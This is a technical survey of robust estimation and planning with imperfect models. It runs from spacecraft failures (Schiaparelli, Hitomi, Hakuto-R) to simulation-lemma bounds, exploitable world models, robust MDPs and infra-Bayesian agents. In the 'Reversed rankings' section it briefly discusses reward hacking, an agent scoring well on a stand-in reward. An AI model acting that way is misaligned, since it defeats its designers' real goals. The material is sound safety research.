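As NASA's Deep Space 1 probe approached the asteroid Braille in 1999, a Kalman filter used camera sightings to estimate the probe's position relative to the asteroid, and this estimate was used to aim the camera. The designers expected the asteroid to be very bright, so they did not include a check to reject implausible measurements. According to Carpenter and D'Souza, the first sighting was false, presumably caused by a cosmic ray hitting the detector, and it shifted the estimate by 30 kilometres. The camera then pointed in the wrong direction and never detected Braille, so the filter never received the measurements that could have corrected the error.

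For the next encounter, engineers rewrote the software to collect sightings before using any of them. It began collecting 32 minutes before closest approach, compared each sighting with its neighbours, and computed its first new trajectory with 10 minutes left. The spacecraft used this version to capture images of the comet Borrelly in 2001, and the Stardust probe later used it at an asteroid and two comets. Comparing sightings with each other avoids a weakness of ordinary editing, which checks new data against an estimate that may be wrong.

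The probe's cruise software used a similar precaution. Each week it recomputed the trajectory from about four weeks of images. It kept the previous trajectory as a reference but discarded the calculated covariance and gave the old estimate almost no weight. Early simulations had shown that keeping the covariance could easily hold the new solution too close to the old one.

The Curiosity rover's landing system was even more defensive. Its radar typically measured speed to within 1 metre per second, but aircraft tests revealed occasional false readings off by 40 metres per second. The engineers ran three estimators in parallel. Each used a different length of recent data and repeatedly removed outliers. One supplied the velocity, and the average of the other two supplied the altitude. In tests, the system tolerated the complete loss of a radar beam.

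This approach resembles set-membership estimation more than it does the standard Kalman filter, because the designers started from a list of faults the system had to survive. But they made the system robust through testing and redundant estimators, without computing a worst-case bound.

### Inflation in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters use covariance inflation on a much larger scale. Canada's weather service, for example, has run an ensemble Kalman filter operationally since 2005. A forecasting model has millions of variables, but a weather service can run it only perhaps a hundred times in parallel, and such a small sample gives unreliable covariances. If the spread of the runs is too small, the filter gives new observations too little weight, and the forecasts can drift away from the real weather.

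Forecasters therefore widen the spread artificially, a practice called inflation. Luo and Hoteit showed that inflation is mathematically a form of H-infinity filtering, and they matched three versions of it to three choices of weights in the H-infinity bound. One version multiplies the covariance before each observation, and another multiplies it afterwards. The third comes from weighting errors in every variable equally, and it widens the spread most in the most uncertain directions.

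They tested the first version on a one-variable system that received four sudden pushes, each lasting 20 steps. The filter's model left out the pushes and a nonlinear term. The table compares the inflated filter's error with that of an ordinary Kalman filter.

| Predicted variance multiplied by | Error during the pushes | Error between the pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | smaller | about the same |
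| 2 | clearly smaller | about the same |
| 10 | much smaller, hardly affected by the pushes | slightly larger |

Inflation seems to do less harm here than it did in the storeroom, partly because past states quickly lose their influence on this system. The ordinary filter therefore already has a gain of about 0.53, and doubling the predicted variance raises it only to about 0.70. With the tenfold setting, the filter also diverged late in the test. Luo and Hoteit suggest that the inflation was too strong for the H-infinity guarantee to hold, but they don't establish the cause.

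Their second test used a 40-variable imitation of the atmosphere and an ensemble of only ten runs. In one case the filter assumed a driving force of 6 when the true value was 8, and in the other it used the correct value. Inflation reduced the average error in both cases. The improvement with the correct value shows that inflation also compensates for the small ensemble, which is a flaw in the filter rather than in the weather model. The third version of inflation was the most sensitive to its setting. Its error was lowest at a moderate setting and then rose rapidly, and the filter diverged at high settings.

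Forecasters adopted inflation years before Luo and Hoteit published this link in 2011. They wanted to stop their filters from ignoring observations and found by experiment that inflation worked. Weather forecasting is therefore good evidence that an H-infinity-type filter can be useful in daily forecasting, but much weaker evidence for choosing a filter by its worst-case bound.

### Worst-case estimators in service

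There are few public records of engineers deploying estimators specifically for their worst-case guarantees. Engineers have routinely used the least-mean-squares rule for decades, but they chose it for its simplicity, long before anyone proved that it was an H-infinity filter.

H-infinity methods have a longer record of use in control than in estimation. Engineers used them to help design the attitude controller for later versions of the Ariane 5 rocket. A controller's success doesn't show how an H-infinity filter would perform in the same vehicle.

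Among systems in regular service, satellite navigation for aircraft comes closest to set-membership estimation. Receivers that use the American WAAS corrections compute a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. For precision approaches, the permitted risk that the error exceeds this distance undetected is about two in ten million. If the protection level is too large for the planned approach, the crew can't use the system for that approach. The calculation uses deliberately widened probability distributions, so it gives a very cautious probabilistic bound rather than a set guaranteed to contain the position.

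The best-known evidence for underwater robots is a 2009 demonstration in which Luc Jaulin applied a set-membership method to data that the French robot Redermor had recorded at sea. He computed regions containing the robot's path and the objects it had detected on the seabed. The demonstration shows that the method can handle real sonar data, but not that operators relied on it during missions.

Military systems are harder to assess because their designers publish little. Hays and Fatemi (2024), in *Combat System Filter Engineering*, explain that a combat system would ideally have one efficient filter that adapts to manoeuvring targets, sensor bias and changing noise. In practice, designers use several filters, often of different types, for different stages between planning and engagement, so each stage can balance smooth estimates against a quick response differently.

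### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Shortly afterwards, the sensor that measured the lander's rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than the designers had expected. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the rapid rotation was real and that the radar altimeter worked as intended.

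The software wrongly treated a reading at the sensor's limit as a measurement of the lander's rotation. It calculated the orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The inquiry report, Tolker-Nielsen's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), puts the resulting error in the estimated orientation at about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

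The radar measured distance along its beam. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical to get the altitude. The estimated angle exceeded 90 degrees, where the cosine is negative, so a correct radar reading produced an altitude below ground. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for the surface. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the lander's real altitude at that point as about 3.7 kilometres and its impact speed as 540 kilometres per hour.

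An H-infinity filter would probably not have saved the lander. It typically gives more weight to new measurements, but the radar could not correct the orientation estimate on its own, and its altitude reading depended on that estimate. The H-infinity bound would still have held, because it allows a large estimation error when the sensor error is large.

A set-membership estimator could have helped if its designers had treated a reading at the sensor's limit as "at least this fast". The set of possible orientations would then have grown very wide, and the radar reading would have eliminated those that put the lander underground. But if engineers had foreseen the problem, they could have added a much simpler rule that rejected negative altitudes and fell back on an earlier estimate. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports the inquiry's view that the lander could still have landed safely with other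 checks. The inquiry also blamed inadequate modelling of the parachute's motion, which had led the designers to expect a shorter saturation.

### Hitomi

Hitomi, an X-ray telescope operated by the Japanese space agency JAXA, broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016. The satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their slowly changing bias with a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the accident to the period after a turn towards a new target, when the filter was re-estimating the gyroscope bias with a high gain so that it would converge quickly. The star tracker's data stopped while the estimate was still far off, and the filter kept the wrong value.

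As a result, the satellite appeared to be rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour when it was not rotating. The control system tried to cancel this motion with its reaction wheels, spinning masses that turn the satellite, and so set the satellite turning. When star tracker data became available again, they differed so much from the estimate that the software rejected them. The check that the satellite was facing the Sun relied on the same estimate, so it did not detect the problem.

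When the wheels approached their limit, the satellite switched to its thrusters. Spaceflight101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble* reports that the thruster settings did not match the satellite's configuration, so the thrusters made it spin faster until parts broke off. Controllers had updated a parameter after extending an instrument boom, and investigators believed they might have done so incorrectly, according to *Japan Abandons All Hope of Saving Ailing Hitomi Astronomy Satellite*. The Register's *Jaxa's litany of errors spun Hitomi to pieces* (2016) adds that the agency had no adequate procedure for such a change.

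The first false assumption was that the latest bias estimate was safe to use whenever the star tracker dropped out. The filter's high gain had helped to produce the wrong estimate, so a more responsive filter would not have solved this. A limit on how quickly a gyroscope's bias can change might have caught the error, either as a bound in a set-membership estimator or as a simple check. The Sun sensors could have given independent evidence that the satellite was turning away. The thruster settings were an error in the controller's model, so a better state estimate would not have corrected them.

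### Hakuto-R

The plausibility check caused the failure of Hakuto-R, a spacecraft that the Japanese company ispace tried to land on the Moon in April 2023. According to the findings ispace published a month later, the lander passed over the rim of a crater during its descent, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The altimeter correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude, but the reading differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on.

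The lander continued on its inertial sensors and slowed as planned for touchdown. When its estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It descended slowly until it ran out of fuel and then fell. ispace had included the check to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. The company had changed the landing site after a major design review, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

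The false assumption was that a large disagreement must come from the sensor. Without the check, either an H-infinity filter or an ordinary Kalman filter would have kept using the altimeter and should have corrected the altitude estimate. With a set-membership estimator, the altimeter reading could have left no possible altitude. That would have revealed a contradiction, but not whether the altimeter, the inertial estimate or the assumed terrain was wrong.

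Removing the check would have exposed the lander to the kind of fault that ruined the Braille flyby. A cosmic ray produces one false sighting, whereas a working altimeter over lower ground keeps giving readings that agree with each other and with the lander's motion. The neighbour comparison that engineers added after Braille uses this difference. A similar test might have restored the altimeter to use, but a sensor stuck at a wrong value can also give consistent readings, so the designers would still have needed a terrain map or a second sensor.

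### Successes and excess caution

These accidents are well documented because they destroyed expensive spacecraft. The same weaknesses may go unnoticed when a landing succeeds. According to IFLScience, ESA's director general, Jan Wörner, said after the Schiaparelli inquiry that if the sensor had not saturated and the landing had succeeded, the agency would probably not have found the other weak spots.

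The number of filter failures depends on what engineers attribute to the filter. The preface to NASA's handbook states that the agency's crewed and robotic missions flew "without a failure ever attributed to an EKF". A later chapter describes the Braille flyby, where a Kalman-type filter accepted a false sighting and lost its target. A spacecraft depends on both the filter and the checks on its data, though one could blame this loss on the missing data check alone. The probe also survived and later completed a successful comet encounter, which may be another reason the flyby doesn't count as a failure.

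Excess caution leaves even less evidence. An overly responsive filter may use fuel on unnecessary corrections, and an underweighted one may take longer to settle, but neither is likely to prompt an inquiry if the mission succeeds. Engineers occasionally find a defect by studying data from a successful mission. Curiosity's radar picked up blowing dust near the ground, which made the landing somewhat less accurate. Engineers changed the editing settings for the Mars 2020 landing, and the new settings rejected such readings, with better results.

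Engineers also keep familiar filters for reasons that have little to do with average error. A design that has already flown comes with tested software, known failure modes and people who can interpret its telemetry. After the Braille flyby, the Deep Space 1 team acknowledged that a Kalman filter with a data editor could have worked in principle, but chose the batch method partly because they knew it well. The absence of H-infinity filters from NASA's handbook therefore doesn't show that they perform badly in flight. To compare the designs fairly, engineers would need to know how many missions used each one, including missions where nothing went wrong, and how often the errors it guards against occurred.

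## Theory: planning with a learned model that is wrong

Engineers usually write down the model for a classical filter, but an agent with a world model has to learn its model from data and then use it to choose actions. For linear systems, some of the classical guarantees still hold almost unchanged when the model is learned. Choosing actions causes more trouble, because a planner's search tends to lead it to situations the model gets wrong.

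### Learning a Kalman filter from data

The closest link between the two fields is a Kalman filter whose matrices are learned from data. *Sample Complexity of Kalman Filtering for Unknown Systems* (Tsiamis, Matni and Pappas, 2019) uses one recording of N sensor readings from a linear system with unknown matrices to estimate F, H and the gain K, then builds a filter from the estimates. As with PlaNet's latent state, the readings don't determine the learned state's coordinates, so the results hold after a suitable change of coordinates. The error is the root-mean-square distance between the learned filter's predictions and those of the ideal Kalman filter, which has the true matrices.

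The obvious method is certainty equivalence, which means using the estimated model as if it were exactly right. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that this works if the estimation errors are small compared with the speed at which the ideal filter forgets its own mistakes. For a single number and a sensor with a known scale, the condition is

2 × (error in f + error in K) ≤ 1 − (f − K),

where f − K is the fraction of an old error that remains after one step.

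The theorem excludes the original storeroom, which has f = 1, so suppose instead that the storeroom leaks heat and its temperature moves 5 per cent of the way back to the outside temperature at each step. Then f is 0.95, the ideal gain for predicting the next temperature is 0.058, and the two errors together must stay below 0.054. If an engineer estimates f as 0.99 and the gain as 0.01, the errors exceed that limit. The learned filter then takes 34 steps to halve an error, compared with 6 for the ideal filter.

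The paper's robust filter guards against such slow forgetting. It can use several past innovations instead of only the latest. An optimisation finds the filter closest to the certainty-equivalent filter among all those that amplify noise by no more than a chosen limit. If the certainty-equivalent filter already satisfies the limit, the optimisation returns it unchanged.

Both filters' error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The constant in front is larger when the effect of past inputs fades slowly in the ideal filter or in the system itself. But research on systems with a fully visible state suggests that slow systems are easier to identify, because each disturbance affects the data for longer.

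In simulations of a system with three states, the certainty-equivalent and robust filters had similar average errors and differed mainly in their worst runs. Tsiamis and colleagues looked at the runs in which the certainty-equivalent filter's slowest-decaying error shrank by less than 3 per cent per step. The worst error in these runs was about 70 for that filter and about 5 for the robust one. Across all runs, the robust filter's error was never more than 1.64 times the certainty-equivalent filter's.

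### Certainty equivalence in control

A controller that treats a learned model as exact, an approach called certainty equivalence, can also do well. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies linear systems whose cost is the average of squared deviations and squared control effort. It shows that the extra cost of certainty equivalence grows as ε², where ε is the largest error in the model's matrices. For an earlier robust controller by Sarah Dean and colleagues, the guaranteed bound on the extra cost grows as ε. Since ε typically falls as 1/√N with N data samples, the extra cost falls as 1/N for certainty equivalence, while the robust controller's bound falls as 1/√N.

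As with the low price of a little robustness in a filter, the square arises because the cost is flat around its minimum. Suppose the storeroom has an adjustable heater and the deviation x from the target temperature follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where u is the heater setting and b its strength. If b is 1 and the engineer estimates 0.98, the cost rises by 0.006 per cent. With an estimate of 0.8, the error is ten times as large and the cost rises by 0.6 per cent, about a hundred times as much.

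The guarantee fails if the model error is too large for the particular system. Suppose the heater is very weak, with b = 0.01, and the engineer estimates −0.01. The error is again 0.02, but the controller cools the room when it should heat it, and the deviation grows by 1 per cent at every step. Mania and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single limit on ε can work for all systems. If the true b is tiny and the estimate is zero, control has no effect in the model, and the equations for the optimal controller have no solution.

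The theorems also guarantee stability for certainty equivalence only at a much smaller ε than for the robust controller. The robust controller is therefore the better choice when data are scarce, and certainty equivalence when they are plentiful, as Dean and colleagues had found in experiments.

The square law also holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state. This doesn't contradict Doyle's counterexample, because the constants in the theorem depend on the system and can be very large for a fragile system. A more serious restriction for world models is that ε shrinks to zero only if the real system has the assumed linear form.

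### Why planning makes model errors worse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward favours plans whose reward the model overestimates. By contrast, an ordinary disturbance, such as a gust of wind, does not depend on the filter's errors.

Suppose an agent uses a model to compare 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. On average, the model overrates the plan it ranks highest by about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9, so after a more thorough search, the chosen plan falls further short of its predicted value. The search favors plans with large errors in their favor, much as nature in the H-infinity game chooses the disturbances that most increase the estimation error.

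Rollouts make the problem worse because no measurements correct them. With the heater left on, the storeroom filter's lag levels off at just under 1 degree, but a rollout of the same model is 1 degree off after 10 steps and 10 degrees off after 100.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn to earn rewards, has a general bound on such errors. It usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead counts λᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where λ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can be at most

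h = 1/(1 − λ),

which also serves as a measure of how far ahead the agent plans. For λ = 0.9, this effective horizon is 10 steps.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Assume that the model has the rewards right, and let E be the largest error in the total reward it predicts for a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. Then

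E ≤ λδh + λE.

The term λδh covers the cases in which the model moves to a wrong state at the next step, which can change all later rewards, worth at most h. The term λE covers the errors that the model makes from then on. Solving for E gives

E ≤ λδh/(1 − λ) = δh(h − 1).

This is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in research on exploration. The error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a mistake can happen at any step and affect every step after it.

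For long horizons the bound exceeds the largest possible reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which adds a fresh error of δ at every step even after the model has already gone completely astray. They instead track the probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. In the worst case the model is wrong about all the reward outside this overlap, which gives

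E ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

They also construct a pair of two-state processes that reaches this bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds under the same assumptions. The table shows both bounds for a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability.

| Effective horizon, and largest possible total reward | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
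| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

If a model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most E, the policy the planner chooses can be worse than the best policy by up to 2E. This is because the model may underestimate the best policy's value by E and overestimate the chosen policy's value by E.

The lemma is hard to apply to a learned world model, because δ has to bound the model's error in every state and for every action. A model trained on limited data may be accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere, and a single state where it is badly wrong makes δ large for the whole model. The measure is also too strict for continuous quantities. If a model predicts with certainty that a cup will stop a millimetre from where it really stops, all its probability is on the wrong state and δ is 1. Bounds that use the distance between predicted and real states avoid this problem, as the Wasserstein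 distance does for filters, but they need an assumption about how quickly small errors grow.

### Reversed rankings

A planner doesn't need accurate reward predictions as long as the model ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) therefore defines a model as exploitable if some policy π is strictly better than another policy π′ in reality but strictly worse according to the model.

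As an example, a delivery robot can use two routes and earns a reward of 1 for each completed trip. Route A is safe, but each trip on route B has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the robot permanently stuck. The learned model swaps the two routes, treating A as risky and B as safe, perhaps because the robot got stuck once on route A during training for a reason that will not recur. The table gives the total discounted rewards for λ = 0.99.

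| Policy | Real value | Value under the swapped model | Value under a gloomy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Always route B | 50 | 100 | 34 |

With the swapped model, the robot chooses route B and earns half what it could have, although the model misplaces only 1 per cent of the probability on either route. The gloomy model adds 1 percentage point to the risk on both routes. Its error per trip is just as large and its value for route A is just as wrong, but it ranks the routes correctly, so the robot loses nothing. With a shorter horizon of λ = 0.9, the robot loses only 0.8 out of 10 by using the swapped model.

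Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable if the agent has many policies to choose from. The exceptions are models under which all policies are equally good and models that rank all policies in their true order. If policies may change over time, every other model is exploitable.

This is because a tie in the model's ratings can always be turned into a wrong ranking. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality but the model rates them equally. If the model rates a third policy higher than both, the agent can choose at random at the start, following the third policy with a tiny probability and π′ otherwise. The model then rates this mixture above π, but the change is so small that the mixture is still worse in reality. If the model rates the third policy lower, the agent can mix it into π instead, and the model then rates the mixture below π′ even though it is still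 better in reality.

The result still holds for policies that don't change over time if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. It also holds among nearly optimal policies, so ruling out obviously bad behaviour doesn't prevent reversals. But the theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists, not that the planner will choose the worse policy or that the difference matters. Among policies that are all within 1 per cent of the real optimum, a reversal can reduce real performance by at most that 1 per cent.

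The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in for the reward its designers care about. In their setting, the dynamics are right and the reward function is wrong. Any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking with a suitable false reward, but some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward function can reverse the ranking of two buttons, but a wrong dynamics model cannot.

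The two problems also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, there is always a stand-in reward that ranks the policies differently from the true one, perhaps by adding ties, without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this guarantee does not hold for models. Their counterexample is harmless, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly, but it does not settle which finite lists would be safe.

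They get a more useful result by ignoring small reversals. Suppose a designer cares only if reality and the model each prefer their favourite by more than a tolerance g. No such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

½ [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)],

which is a little more than √(g/δ). The formula comes from setting the tight simulation bound equal to g. With a tolerance of 1, the reward for a single delivery, a model with δ = 0.01 is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan about nine times as far ahead. The two-route example shows that the limit can't be longer in general, although a particular model may be safe well beyond it.

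### Robust decision processes

Instead of shortening the horizon, a designer can plan for the worst model in an uncertainty set. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard theory of robust Markov decision processes in 2005. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. The value of a state is then

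V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + λ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

The agent chooses an action, then nature chooses the worst probabilities in the set, much as in the H-infinity game. In the delivery example, if the designer allows a risk of 0 to 1 per cent on both routes, each route has a worst-case value of 50. The robust planner therefore avoids being misled but has no reason to prefer the safe route.

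The equation lets nature choose a model separately at every step, an assumption called rectangularity, so a computer can solve the problem one state at a time. If nature had to commit to one model for the whole run, the worst model would depend on the agent's entire plan, and the problem would generally be much harder.

This assumption can make the agent far too cautious about lasting conditions. Suppose a drone that flies at 5 metres per second has to reach a point 120 metres away and return. A steady wind of 1 metre per second blows along the route, but the drone's operator doesn't know which way. In either case, the drone has a headwind on one leg and a tailwind on the other, so the trip takes 30 + 20 = 50 seconds. In a robust decision process, nature can reverse the wind at the halfway point, so that the drone has a headwind on both legs and the trip takes 60 seconds. With a battery that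 lasts 55 seconds, the robust planner would reject a trip that the drone could complete in either wind. It also wouldn't use a headwind on the way out to predict the wind on the return leg.

The uncertainty sets are also hard to obtain. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that the theory assumes the probabilities in every state are roughly known. To learn them, an agent would have to enter the failure states it should avoid. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), most research on learning in robust decision processes avoids this problem by training the agent in a simulator and assuming that reality lies within some distance of it. This helps only if someone can build a sufficiently accurate simulator.

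### Pessimism over plausible models

Cohen and Hutter let the data determine the uncertainty set. Their agent starts with a list of possible world models, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. At each step it collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models. Each model describes the whole future, so the worst case can't switch between models halfway through a plan, as it could in the drone example.

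A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide when to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by a random margin. It also defers if its own worst case is zero for every policy.

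Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and whose occurrence is not too hard to compute. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if the designers never thought of it.

The proof relies on a trap model, which matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can distinguish it from the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the trap model is always in the set the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. Similarly, a set-membership estimator keeps every state that its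 measurements haven't ruled out.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the trap model has a thousandth of that. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, the theorem requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for an initial period would raise the probability of the true model, so a lower β would be enough. The theorem's guarantee also applies to every kind of precedent, so the agent may avoid harmless or beneficial novelties as well.

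This agent is impractical because its calculations are intractable for all but very simple lists of models, and because the true model has to be on the list. For example, if the storeroom engineer's list contained only directionless random walks, pessimism would give no protection when someone leaves the heater on.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. They argue that this is the normal case, because the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it. In their theory, a hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave the rest unspecified. It assigns each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges the action by the worst distribution in the set.

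Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. People are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the hypothesis allows a whole set of distributions for their behaviour. The storeroom's set-membership bound of 0.15 degrees per step is also a hypothesis of this kind.

Appel and Kosoy's guarantee is a bound on regret. Each hypothesis has a maximin value, which is the highest average reward an action can secure against the worst case the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, the guarantee limits how far the agent's total reward over T rounds can fall below T times this value. In the two settings they work out in detail, the bound grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. One of these settings is a robust decision process with finitely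 many states that restarts after each episode. Their algorithm for it isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

Updating such hypotheses needs care, because a worst-case agent can otherwise abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent will see a red or a green light with equal probability and has two models, A and B, with no basis for preferring either. After green, it receives a reward of 10 under A and nothing under B, whatever it does. After red, it chooses between a gamble that yields nothing under A and 8 under B, and a guaranteed reward of 3.

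| Plan for a red light | Expected total under A | Expected total under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed payment | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before the light appears, the gamble is the better plan. If the light is red and the agent discards the green branch, the worst cases become 0 for the gamble and 3 for the fixed payment, so the agent switches to the fixed payment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update prevents this switch. Each model carries an offset that records the expected reward from branches that didn't happen, here 5 for A and 0 for B. With the offsets included, the comparison stays as it was in the table, and the agent keeps the gamble. This choice is open to doubt, since the reward for green can no longer arrive. The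 rule suits an agent that values following the plan it would have chosen in advance.

Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment where probabilities did not describe the uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, it becomes an ordinary Bayesian agent. Problems without a changing state don't involve rollouts, so the experiment doesn't test how the method would handle a world model's compounding errors.

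### Do worst cases paralyse an agent?

A common objection to all these designs is that an agent planning for the worst will do nothing useful. With a rich enough list of models, some model predicts disaster for every action, including doing nothing, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The objection has some experimental support. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

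They reply that the threshold β excludes improbable disasters, and that the mentor takes over when every remaining option looks hopeless. They also show that the agent can improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives ½. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Their reply depends on a mentor who is safe and can answer in time.

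Appel and Kosoy reply that an agent with low regret also takes advantage of a world that isn't hostile. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the regret bound applies to each of them. Suppose that "people may do anything" guarantees the household robot an average reward of 0.2, while "people step aside when the robot approaches" guarantees 0.8. If both are true, the robot's long-run average reward will be at least 0.8. Including the cautious hypothesis doesn't lower this guarantee, but the robot can only benefit from people's cooperation if one of its hypotheses describes that cooperation.

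The two replies differ on how much harm a mistake can do. Appel and Kosoy assume repeated rounds with bounded rewards, so the robot can approach people to find out whether they step aside, and it loses no more than that round's reward if the round goes badly. Cohen and Hutter allow for traps, from which an agent can never recover. No regret bound is possible in that general setting, because an agent cannot learn which actions are traps without risking one.

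## Experiments: worst-case planning in learned world models

Worst-case planning needs an uncertainty set that contains the real system and not much else. Nobody can specify such a set for a learned world model from physical knowledge, so researchers derive it from recorded data or from the disagreement between several models. They run most of their tests in simulation and a few on real robots.

### Pessimism with a fixed data set

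The first well-known designs came from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out its plans. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020), uses an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same or overlapping data to predict the same things. It lowers each predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the networks' predicted uncertainty. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues (2020), also uses an ensemble, but it ends a rollout with a very low reward if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. RAMBO, by Marc Rigter and colleagues (2022), is closer to the H-infinity game. It retrains the model to predict lower returns for the agent's current policy while still fitting the recordings.

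These methods keep the agent away from plans that the recordings don't support, including good ones. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes this as giving up exploration and generalisation for robustness, and proposes repairing the model instead. A person picks the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and training then makes the model assign it a higher probability. The comparisons concentrate on situations where the predictions of an ensemble differ. In tests on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells, a program with access to the true moves stood in for the person, and 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent.

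### A relative-entropy ball in latent space

Seo and Bajcsy built an uncertainty set for world models that learn from camera images. For each latent state and action, the model predicts a distribution over the next latent state. An adversary may replace it with any distribution whose relative entropy from the prediction is at most ε. Levy and Nikoukhah's filter uses the same kind of set. Relative entropy also suits these world models because training already minimises it between what the dynamics predict and what the encoder infers from the next image. This ties the measure to real transitions, which ordinary distance between latent states does not do.

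Some latent states inside the ball correspond to nothing physical, so Seo and Bajcsy add an out-of-distribution limit. A separate network scores how unfamiliar a latent state is relative to the training data, and the adversary may put only a small probability on states that score above a threshold.

They set both limits by conformal calibration, a statistical method that sizes a set on held-out data. For the radius ε in their simulated-car experiment, the procedure was:

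1. Run the trained model on 1,000 recorded trajectories that it did not learn from.
2. At each step, compute the relative entropy between what the encoder infers from the new image and what the dynamics predicted.
3. Keep the largest value from each trajectory.
4. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 991st smallest as ε.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recordings, its largest value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Its value therefore stays within ε at every step with a probability of at least 991/1,001, or 99 per cent. Ranking whole trajectories avoids the false assumption that successive steps are independent. The same argument, applied to the out-of-distribution limit, bounds how often the check rejects a realistic state, but not how often it accepts an impossible one.

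### The game between action and disturbance

Seo and Bajcsy use this set mainly to build a safety filter. Unlike a state estimator, a safety filter checks the actions that another controller proposes and replaces dangerous ones. It needs a safety value for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over p in U(z, a) of E[V(z′)] },

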